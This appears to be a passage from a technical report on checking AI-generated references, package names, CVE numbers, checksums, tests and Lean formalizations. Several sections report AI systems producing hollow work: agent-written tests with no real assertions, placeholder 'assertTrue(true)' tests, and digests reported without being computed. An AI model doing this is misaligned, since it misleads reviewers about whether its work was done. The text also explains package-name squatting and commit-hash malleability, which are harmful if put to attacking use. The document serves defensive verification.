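Errors in parsing PDFs can make real references look fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found, and read this as a sign of widespread fabrication. İlter later repeated the work using the papers' source files. The original program had captured extra text after valid identifiers, which made the lookups fail, and had extracted no references from 16 papers. None of the 939 references it had flagged was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabricated references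 among 9,012 (0.14%), nine of them in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

A program typically looks up a reference by its identifier first. If the reference has none, the method in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) retrieves the ten closest titles from OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, and picks the best match by title, first author and year. No index is complete, so a real work may have no record. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger gave language models up to five database lookups per reference. With lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the false references in their test but also flagged 43% of the real ones, more than three times as many as without lookups. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a work only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict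 with a record.

A lookup can also confirm an invented reference, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for works that seem not to exist. A program that treats any database entry as proof that a work exists would accept these.

A program that compares fields has to tolerate legitimate differences, such as a preprint that came out a year before the journal version. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, and another 188 were acceptable variants. But a tolerant program misses mixtures of real and invented details. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined a real work's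 subject with invented authors, and automatic comparison of the authors flagged only two of them.

The final judgment may come from fixed rules, a language model or a person. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models with web search averaged 38% accuracy at judging whether references were valid, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Newer models do much better. In the *HALLMARK* tests, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of false references without lookups, but it also flagged 15% of real ones. Some models flag real papers more often if they did not see them in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

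In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr compared five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. They counted 33 as problematic, including some with wrong identifiers or mismatched authors as well as works they could not find.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
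| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. The sample is small, and a single document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references. HalRef may have done poorly partly because its developer built it for papers in the format of one group of conferences. Badalova and Mayr conclude that these tools are useful for a first screening but that a person should check whatever they flag. All five tools compare bibliographic details, so none would catch a real, correctly described source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

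### What a flag is worth

A flag is even less reliable in ordinary use than in such a test, because a third of the test references were problematic and few references in real papers are. Suppose a journal screens 27,700 papers and one in 277 contains an invented reference, the Columbia team's figure for early 2026. Then 100 papers are affected and 27,600 are clean. If the tool catches 95% of the affected papers and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, it flags 95 affected papers and 552 clean ones, so only about 15% of its 647 flags are right. An editor who treated each flag as proof would make 552 false accusations.

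A tool that wrongly flags only 2% of clean papers would also have to be far better than those in the table, because it has to check many references in each paper. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' study had 39 references. If a tool wrongly flags 2% of real references, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reference in about 55% of clean papers. Less than 1% of the papers it flagged would then contain an invented reference. To wrongly flag only 2% of clean papers, it could make a mistake on only about one real reference in 2,000.

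Several flags in the same paper are stronger evidence than one. When Sakai and colleagues checked the flagged papers by hand, they found an invented reference in about 5% of those with a single flag and 77% of those with four or more. But most of the 295 affected papers had only one or two flags. If the researchers had checked only papers with at least four, they would have found 59 of the affected papers.

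## Invented packages, identifiers and checksums, and tests that check nothing

Programmers usually build software partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A list of packages in a design document suggests that somebody chose them and got the software to run with them. Models invent package names much as they invent papers, but a computer may try to install an invented package before anyone looks up the name.

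### Packages that nobody published

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the first thorough measurement in *Package Hallucinations*. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 distinct package names.

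These names are a security risk because anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for someone to install it. When Spracklen and colleagues repeatedly asked models the same question, about 45% of the invented names appeared every time.

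Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names in their answers. Commercial models had therefore barely improved in two years, although the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the others. None of the models had tools, so the figures don't apply to an agent that looks names up in the registry.

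Counting invented packages is as error-prone as counting invented papers. An earlier version of Churilov's study used old lists of packages, and its rates of invention fell by about a fifth when he checked every name against the live registries. The largest single cause of the drop was that the earlier version had counted some correct Python imports as inventions. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code (a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`).

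Attackers have so far made little use of this opportunity. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, 25 belonged to real packages about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

Invented names can spread without an attacker's help. In January 2026 Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, published an empty package called react-codeshift, a name that blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 public code repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it. All of them traced back to one batch of 47 model-written instruction files, which other people had copied. The empty package kept getting one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes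 to agents following the instructions.

Instruction files of this kind, known as skills, are also listed in registries, and models invent names for skills that don't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models and agents to recommend skills. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names they gave did not exist, even though nearly all of them could search the web and were told to do so first. Searching for an invented name such as "text-editor-tool" returns many pages about real text editors, but none shows that a skill with that name exists.

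A reviewer's first step should be to look up the name in the registry, but this stops working once somebody has registered the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, either as low-quality packages published to occupy the name or as lookalikes of well-known ones. In these cases the package is real but isn't the one the code needs. So it's also worth checking who published the package and when, and whether it contains the functions that the code calls. Spracklen and colleagues also advise developers to record a hash of each package, so that the installer rejects any other file.

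### Vulnerability numbers

Security documents refer to known flaws by their numbers in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE-2016-3722, for example, is a flaw in Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. The number contains only a year and a serial number, so a model can't connect it to Jenkins unless it learned the entry in training or looks it up.

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested what ChatGPT does with such numbers. They took 100 real ones from GitHub's database of security advisories and used a script to generate 100 fake ones, making sure that none of the fakes were in the US National Vulnerability Database. They asked ChatGPT to give each number's title, affected product, severity, type of weakness, date and description.

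One evaluator judged that a reader might believe 96% of the advisories for real numbers and 97% of those for fake ones. When the evaluator compared the advisories for real numbers with the originals, 95 out of 100 descriptions were totally different, and none was even "quite similar". ChatGPT had made up nearly all of the advisories, whether or not the number was real. When the researchers asked it whether the fake numbers were real, it flagged none of them as fake.

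The request for advisories may have encouraged this, because it told ChatGPT to return the labeled fields "without other text", which left little room to say that no such entry existed. ChatGPT did much better when it was given a description and asked for the number. It was right for 94 of 100 real advisories, perhaps because a description contains much more information than a serial number. The study covers one product that has changed a great deal since, and an agent that can query the catalog does not need to guess. A reviewer can check a number in a minute by opening its entry and comparing the product and version with those in the document, which also catches a real number attached to the wrong flaw.

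### Checksums

SHA-256 is the most common cryptographic hash for identifying files. Its output, or digest, has 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). One of these two lines is the SHA-256 digest of the three letters "abc". The other is a made-up string, and nobody ran an algorithm to get it:

```
9c41e7d05ab2f3688e1d74c09b3fa652d7804ce1f5932ab86d0ce74f13a85b29
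ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad
```

Recomputing the digest shows which is genuine, and takes one command on a Linux computer:

```
printf 'abc' | sha256sum
```

The output is the lower string. For a file, the command is `sha256sum` followed by the file's name.

A digest that someone writes without running the algorithm has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of being right, because there are 2^256 possible digests. A guess can't be nearly right either, because changing one letter of the input changes about half the digest's bits. OpenAI extends its argument about birthdays to encrypted messages, which a model can't reliably decrypt without breaking the cipher.

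A model could give a correct digest without running a hash command in two ways. It can remember a digest that appears often in its training text. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found traces of such memory in BLOOM-176B, an older open model, and notes that the digest of an empty string under MD5, an older hash function, appears in many error messages and programs. A model could also do the arithmetic step by step in its written reasoning, but SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks with 64 rounds of calculation each, so a one-megabyte file would need about a million rounds. Neither method would work for a new version of the pump's software. If the record of an agent's run shows no command that computes a hash, the digest in its report is almost certainly invented.

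Nobody appears to have measured how often models invent checksums. The nearest evidence comes from *Automated Creation of Source Code Variants of a Cryptographic Hash Function Implementation* (2024), in which models rewrote a program for SHA-1, an older hash function. Some of the rewritten programs produced strings that had the right length, 40 characters, but were not SHA-1 digests. A reviewer should therefore recompute a digest with a standard tool, not a script the same model wrote.

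If the two digests differ, the file may be damaged or the wrong version, or the digest in the document may be invented. If they match, the reviewer has the same bytes as whoever computed the original digest. Researchers have produced different files with the same digest under MD5 and SHA-1, but not under SHA-256. Other claims about the file need more evidence:

| Claim about a software update | Evidence needed besides a matching digest |
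|---|---|
| It has the same bytes as the file that somebody hashed | None |
| It is the file the manufacturer released | Proof that the published digest came from the manufacturer |
| It is the file that passed the tests | A test record from the time of the tests that includes the digest |
| It is the file the reviewers approved | A signed approval that includes the digest |
| It works correctly | The tests or proofs themselves |

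Churilov wrote down his analysis plan before checking the registries for his study, and the paper gives part of the plan's SHA-256 digest. Anyone can confirm that the published plan matches it. The match doesn't show that he wrote the plan before he saw any results, because the dates come from his own computer. He calls them self-attested.

A digest also need not be the only name for its contents. Programmers commonly track versions of their code with Git, which identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash. They can sign a commit with a private key, and the hosting site GitHub then checks the signature and shows a "Verified" badge. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that even a verified hash is not a unique name for that version.

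A commit's signature covers the files, the author, the date and the message. The commit's hash covers all of these and the signature too. But one signature can have several valid forms. In ECDSA, a common scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and the pair (r, n − s) is equally valid, where n is a public constant. Anyone can do this subtraction without the private key and so create a second commit with the same files, the same message and a valid signature, but a different hash. Ginesin found similar tricks for the other main types of signature, and GitHub marked the altered commits "Verified" as well.

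Because of this, a company that blocks a malicious commit by its hash won't block a second commit with the same code and a different hash. An attacker still can't put different code under an existing hash, and anyone who asks for the original full hash gets the original code. A reviewer can therefore treat matching hashes as proof of the same code. But if the approval names one commit and the release names another, someone has to compare the files to find out whether the code differs.

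### Tests that check nothing

An assertion is the part of a software test that compares the observed result with the expected one. A test with no assertion, or with one that can hardly fail, is hollow because it would pass on almost any code.

Suppose the pump may give a bolus only after its self-test, and only if at least ten minutes have passed since the last one:

```python
def bolus_allowed(self_test_done, minutes_since_last):
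    return self_test_done and minutes_since_last >= 10

def test_bolus_allowed():
    result = bolus_allowed(False, 30)
    assert result is not None
```

The test runs every line of the function, so a coverage tool, which counts the lines that tests execute, reports 100%. But the assertion checks only that the function returns something.

Mutation testing exposes tests that check nothing. A program makes small changes to the code, such as swapping one operator for another, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make the tests fail.

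Changing `and` to `or` makes the pump allow a bolus before the self-test is complete. `bolus_allowed(False, 30)` then returns True instead of False, but the test still passes because it only checks that the result is not None. It also passes when `>=` is changed to `>`, so its mutation score is 0 out of 2. Replacing the assertion with `assert result == False` kills the `or` mutant. Killing the `>` mutant requires a test at exactly ten minutes, such as `assert bolus_allowed(True, 10) == True`.

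A mutation score below 100% doesn't always mean the tests are faulty. Swapping the two conditions on either side of `and` produces a mutant that gives the same answers as the original, so no test can kill it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general method can identify all such mutants, though they are usually rare.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files that coding agents had proposed in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 80.2% contained no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists. This figure overstates how often agents leave a project with tests that check little or nothing, because a change to an existing file may leave good assertions elsewhere in the file untouched. Among new files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex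 to 67% for Claude Code. The study classified assertions by matching patterns in the text, so an assertion it counted as strong may still check the wrong thing.

Banik and colleagues had no human tests for comparison. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) did in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They analyzed 114,134 accepted contributions to 391 Java projects up to April 2026, comparing contributions within the same project. Tests that developers added with an agent's help were more likely to contain an assertion than those added without detectable help (the odds were 1.71 times as high). Both groups of tests covered the new code about equally well. The comparison leaves out contributions that reviewers rejected.

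*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that where agents changed both code and tests, their tests increased the coverage of the changed code in only 35.9% of Java contributions and 22.5% of Python ones. Some of the tests that did not increase coverage may still have been useful. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that many of the tests that engineers at Meta accepted from a model-based tool covered no new lines but killed many more mutants.

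In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied which mistakes tests written by language models miss. Four models, including GPT-5.4, each wrote tests for 895 complicated Java functions in four ways. When the researchers changed a function's return value, the assertions caught the change about 84% of the time, provided the test reached that code. The tests were much weaker on unusual situations. They tried a negative number in only 23.8% of the cases that called for one, and when the researchers emptied a block of error-handling code, the tests caught it only 10% of the time. Tests written by people have long had the same bias toward normal use, but in a pump, the code that handles a blocked line or a failed sensor matters most.

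One of the four methods used Panta, a tool that has a model write and repair tests. In 1,073 of 3,580 attempts, Panta delivered a placeholder test whose only assertion was `assertTrue(true)`. Shi and colleagues removed these before scoring, but a report that counts only passing tests could include them.

Even a perfect mutation score can mislead, because mutation testing treats the existing code as correct. Suppose the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`. A model that writes tests by reading the code might then add `assert bolus_allowed(False, 30) == True`. The test passes on the faulty code and kills the mutant that changes `or` to `and`, even though that mutant is the correct program.

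*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined this problem using 101,123 tests from 11 models and 318 functions with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher coverage or mutation scores also tended to catch more of the real bugs. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage was no longer a reliable guide. Mutation testing could not be used, because it requires tests that pass on the existing code, and a test that exposes the bug fails. To judge such a test, a reviewer has to take the expected answer from the requirement. The pump's requirement allows no bolus during the self-test, so the right answer for `bolus_allowed(False, 30)` is False, whatever the code returns.

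## Formal statements that do not say what the original said

A proof, like a test, supports a requirement only as far as it matches that requirement, so a translation of a requirement or theorem into a formal language has to keep its meaning. A formal statement that does this is faithful. The infusion pump team translated by hand. Language models now do this in bulk, mostly for mathematics, and researchers call it autoformalization.

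Prose statements are usually formalized in Lean with Mathlib, a large library of formalized definitions and theorems. Lean first type-checks the formal statement, which catches errors such as adding a number to a set. Then its kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects a proof of the statement. Neither step compares the formal statement with the original prose. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement.

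### The extreme value theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, translate the theorem into Lean in three ways. In lightly edited form:

```lean
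theorem faithful (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem nonempty_omitted (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem quantifiers_swapped (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
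    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line of each version is the conclusion, and the lines above it are the hypotheses. `∃ x ∈ K` means "there is an x in K", and `∀ y ∈ K` means "for every y in K". The faithful version therefore claims that a single point x is at least as high as every point y.

The version without "nonempty" is false. The empty set is compact, and every function on it is trivially continuous, so the hypotheses hold. But the conclusion fails because the set contains no point x.

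The swapped version lets each y have its own x. This is the difference between "some dose is safe for every patient" and "every patient has some safe dose". Choosing x = y always works, because `f y ≤ f y`, and the whole proof fits on one line:

```lean
fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩
```

The proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. The conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, a function with no maximum there.

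All three versions type-check. A prover will fail to prove the false one, and a search for counterexamples may find that the empty set is one, so someone has a reason to reread the statement. The swapped version is more dangerous because it passes every mechanical check and has a valid proof, so anyone can cite it as the extreme value theorem. A developer who keeps only the translations that a prover can prove will discard the false version but keep the swapped one.

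### What counts as faithful

Two competent mathematicians may formalize the same sentence differently and both be right. Mohammad and Sheikh therefore define faithfulness against a range of acceptable readings. For a sentence N, they imagine a probability distribution D_N over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. A candidate F is ε-faithful to N if

`Pr[ T ⊢ F ↔ I ] ≥ 1 − ε`

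where I is a reading drawn at random from D_N, and `T ⊢ F ↔ I` means that the background theory T (here Lean with Mathlib) proves that F and I imply each other. If ε is 0.1, F must be provably equivalent to readings that carry at least 90% of the probability. Nobody ever writes the distribution out.

Taken literally, this definition fails on the most dangerous example, the swapped version of the extreme value theorem. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two statements provable from the library are provably equivalent. For example, one can prove that "5 is prime" implies "the square root of 2 is irrational" by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion outright, and the converse can be proved the same way. The faithful and swapped versions of the theorem are both provable, so the definition counts both as faithful and excludes only the false version.

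Li and colleagues propose a stricter relation. Two statements match only if a chain of small permitted steps leads from each to the other. A step can rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken a statement by logic alone, such as dropping half of an "and". Each step is meant to change a statement's form without proving anything new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rewriting step can still bring in outside facts, so their programs add further restrictions.

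Researchers call a change of meaning in translation "drift". Mohammad and Sheikh's classes of drift include swapped quantifiers, omitted hypotheses and wrong types. Ammanamanchi and colleagues document more kinds, as does *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open problems. The main ones are:

| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
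| Swapped quantifiers | "Every point has a point at least as high" for "some point is highest" |
| Missing hypothesis | The extreme value theorem without "nonempty" |
| Missing part of the conclusion | An inequality without the requested account of when the two sides are equal |
| Wrong type or domain | A claim about positive integers that also covers 0 |
| Lean's arithmetic conventions | For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 |
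| Wrong library definition | A library "partition" that combines its pieces differently from an ordinary one |
| Contradictory hypotheses | "N is a period and no smaller number is", although Lean counts 0 as a period of everything |

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses applies to no cases, so its proof is trivial. *FormalRx* (2026) divides these errors further, for instance into missing, unnecessary or wrongly expressed premises.

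Classifying drift takes mathematical knowledge, and even experts can get it wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate a missing hypothesis with a textbook theorem about linear maps. The Lean version omits the condition that the space V is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's.

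### Errors in standard collections

Mohammad and Sheikh found drift in 19% of one autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis. Careful people make these errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that its creators formalized and reviewed by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and checked the findings themselves. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In another seven cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

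*Formal Conjectures* requires expert review of every contribution, but its maintainers have still corrected 291 unfaithful statements. They audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most worrying, because a prover could get credit without proving the intended result.

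Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five standard sets of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of the fault. Several versions are copies of the same problems, and half of the certified faults are axioms, or assumptions without proof, in a single set, so neither number is an error rate.

Such errors can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults that neither of two provers had solved. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

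Li and colleagues rechecked 471 pairs of formal statements, each containing a trusted statement and a candidate translation that people had judged correct. They judged that the two statements were not equivalent in 102 of the pairs. The judgments differ partly because the original judges had compared the candidate with the prose rather than with the trusted statement.

### Ways of checking a translation

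Type-checking catches malformed statements but accepts all three versions of the extreme value theorem. Trying to prove a statement catches some false ones, but it accepts the swapped version and can't distinguish a false statement from one that is merely hard to prove. Proof attempts are more useful as an audit. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof, an automatic prover, on its statements and tries to disprove them as well. On inspection, most of the resulting proofs and disproofs expose a faulty statement.

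If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can compare the candidate with it. Comparing the wording works badly because the faithful and swapped versions of the theorem consist of almost the same symbols. Comparing the logic is also unreliable because all provable statements are logically equivalent. Li and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements that were not equivalent in meaning and asked it to prove that the statements in each pair imply each other. Under the most permissive prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for 43 to 45 pairs. A program that also audits the steps in each proof accepted none of these pairs and, under the best prompt, certified 330 of 407 equivalent pairs.

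The reference can also be wrong. A textbook by Sheldon Axler states a theorem for vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, but ProofNet's reference version covers only the complex case. A candidate with the same mistake would pass a comparison with the reference.

Back-translation needs no reference. A model turns the formal statement back into prose, and a person or program compares the result with the original. But the model may recognize a famous theorem and write its usual wording instead of translating the statement it was given. It might well write "a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" when shown the swapped version. It may also leave out conventions such as 2 − 3 = 0, which do not appear in the formula.

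Another option is to ask a model directly whether the two statements match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. The audit of the Annals theorems used newer models and found real mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Both results support using models to decide what an expert should reread.

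### Probing by consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a translation by what follows from it. Their method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting (BPF), has four steps:

1. A model reads the prose and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the original, or from which the original should follow.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and a program discards those that don't type-check.
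3. Lean tries to prove the implications between the candidate and each probe, with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.
4. A program compares the results with the predictions and computes a score from 0 to 1. It accepts candidates that score at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78 and sends the rest to a person.

One candidate formal statement of a theorem about continuous functions on closed intervals left out the word "closed". A probe exposed the omission by applying the statement to f(x) = 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the theorem's conclusion fails.

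To get better probes, a program introduces an error into the original sentence, for instance by swapping two quantifiers. A model then searches for statements that follow from only one of the two versions.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested BPF on DriftBench, their own collection of 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements (their breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132). These are the shares of drifted statements that each method caught, at about 3% false alarms, or 2% for type-checking:

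| Method | All drifted statements | Swapped quantifiers | Wrong types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-checking | 11.4% | 7% | 31% |
| Trying to prove the statement | 41.2% | 46% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 40% |
| Model as judge | 63.3% | 74% | 42% |
| BPF with targeted probes | 89.6% | 94% | 66% |

The abstract credits type-checking with 41.2%, but in the results this is the figure for trying to prove the statement.

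The comparison is biased toward BPF because Mohammad and Sheikh created the drifted statements by applying fixed rules, and BPF's probes target the same kinds of damage. A fairer test used 384 translations that a model had produced and two experts had labeled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, BPF scored 0.77 against the experts and the model judge scored 0.58, while the experts scored 0.81 against each other. BPF therefore seems useful outside its own benchmark, at least for translations by that one model.

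They also offer a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each probe has at least a chance α of exposing the drift. Then k independent probes all miss it with a probability of at most δ = e^(−αk). The prover may also fail to find a proof that exists, with a probability of η per probe. The guarantee is then

`chance of detection ≥ 1 − δ − kη`

Mohammad and Sheikh use 32 probes and estimate η at about 0.07, so kη is 2.24 and the right-hand side is below −1.2. Every probability is at least zero, so this bound guarantees nothing. Adding probes lowers it further, because each one subtracts another 0.07. For swapped quantifiers, where they estimate α at 0.62, the bound is highest with about four probes, at only 64%.

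The guarantee would not hold even with a perfect prover. With η at zero and 32 probes, the formula predicts that BPF will catch more than 99.9% of type errors, for which α is about 0.31, but BPF caught 66%. The theorem assumes that α holds for every statement, but the published values look like averages, and perhaps no available probe works for some statements. The theorem also assumes that one failed probe is enough to flag a statement, while BPF decides by a weighted score. The case for BPF therefore depends on its test results.

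BPF also depends on its prover being weak. A true consequence of the extreme value theorem can be proved without assuming the theorem, so it also follows from the swapped version. BPF can distinguish the two versions only if the prover quickly proves the probe from the faithful version but runs out of time on the swapped one. A stronger prover could prove the probe without using either version, and BPF could then no longer distinguish them.

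In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's case studies, BPF missed a more serious error than they recognize. The theorem concerns groups, which are sets with an operation, such as addition, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. It states that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it never sends two different elements to the same element. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, in which elements need not have inverses. BPF accepted it, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no proof could reveal.

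But the monoid version is false. One counterexample maps the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, under addition, to "no" and "yes", combined with "or". It sends 0 to "no" and every other number to "yes". This map respects the operation and sends only 0 to "no", yet it sends both 1 and 2 to "yes". A probe using this example could have exposed the error, and a separate comparison of the types did flag the change.

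### Finding the faulty phrase

A verdict of "unfaithful" doesn't identify what needs fixing. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests whether models can locate the fault. Each of its 460 items has a statement in prose, its Lean version, and the definitions and conventions needed to interpret them. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in the prose and its context to the matching pieces of Lean. They labeled each of the 4,982 links faithful or unfaithful. If the Lean version leaves out a condition, the link for that condition is labeled unfaithful and has nothing at the Lean end.

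Feng and colleagues tested eight models, and GPT-6 Astra did best at finding defects. Its verdicts on whole statements were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but its F1 score for finding defects was 47.8%. F1 combines the share of real defects the model found with the share of its reported defects that were real. The scoring gives only partial credit for selecting roughly the right phrase, which explains part of the gap. But Astra also found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects.

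A model can therefore correctly judge that a translation is wrong and still miss some of its defects. An engineer who corrected only the defects the model listed would often leave another in place. Running the models again helped little. On average, they missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts. In most of these misses, the model never linked the phrase to its counterpart. Defects that depended on the surrounding text were especially hard, and Astra failed to link 68.6% of them.

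Feng and colleagues then tested models on a companion set of 146 items, showing them the two statements and the Lean definitions but not the surrounding prose or stated assumptions. Without that context, 85 items had more than one reasonable reading, so the right answer was "undecidable". Astra gave that answer for only 28.2% of them, and called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

Astra could understand the statements. Feng and colleagues also gave it two full versions of each of the 85 items, one with context that made the translation faithful and one with context that made it unfaithful. Astra judged both correctly 96.9% of the time. For 52 items, it got both versions right in every attempt, but when the context was missing, it made its own assumption and gave a definite verdict every time. Astra ran at medium reasoning effort, so more effort might improve its scores.

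### If the prose is ambiguous

One could object that prose is often ambiguous, so there may be no single faithful translation. For example, the English sentence stating the extreme value theorem omits the word "nonempty", as does the false Lean version, which is therefore in one sense the more literal translation. Mathematicians add the word because they know what the author meant.

Whether a formal statement is faithful can depend on which source it is supposed to translate. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion thread started by Nguyễn (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, noted that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper, and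 the easier one in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom accepted the Lean statement as a correct version of a question Erdős had asked, though he speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the same statement a misformalization because it is weaker than what Erdős intended.

Mohammad and Sheikh's definition allows for some ambiguity, since it requires a translation to agree with most acceptable readings, not all. If experts split evenly between two readings that are not equivalent, no translation can match the reading of more than half of them. The sentence then has no faithful translation until somebody chooses a reading, and a translator can usefully report this.

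The chosen interpretation can then be recorded. Feng and colleagues attach it to an item as an explicit assumption, and Astra's results suggest that faithfulness is much easier to judge once this is done. *Formal Conjectures* accepts several formal versions of one informal claim. The pump team similarly explained its interpretation of the self-test's time limit.

Attempts at formalization can also improve the original prose. Erdős's problem 978 originally asked whether a certain expression has a property infinitely often. After several attempts to formalize it, the published version gained conditions that the original had left out. But this works only if the translator reports the mistakes it finds. If a model corrects a mistake in its source without saying so, the formal statement is sound and the reader wrongly concludes that the source was too. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by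 introducing errors into valid steps of mathematical reasoning and giving them to an autoformalizer. A faithful translation of an invalid step should be impossible to prove, so if a prover succeeds, the autoformalizer has probably changed the meaning.

No mathematician would accept the swapped version as a reading of the extreme value theorem. Ambiguity also accounts for only a small share of the known errors. Of the 291 fixes in *Formal Conjectures*, 252 (87%) corrected errors made in translating accurate, explicit sources. Another 23 involved conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 involved mistakes in the source itself.

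## Program specifications that wrong code can satisfy

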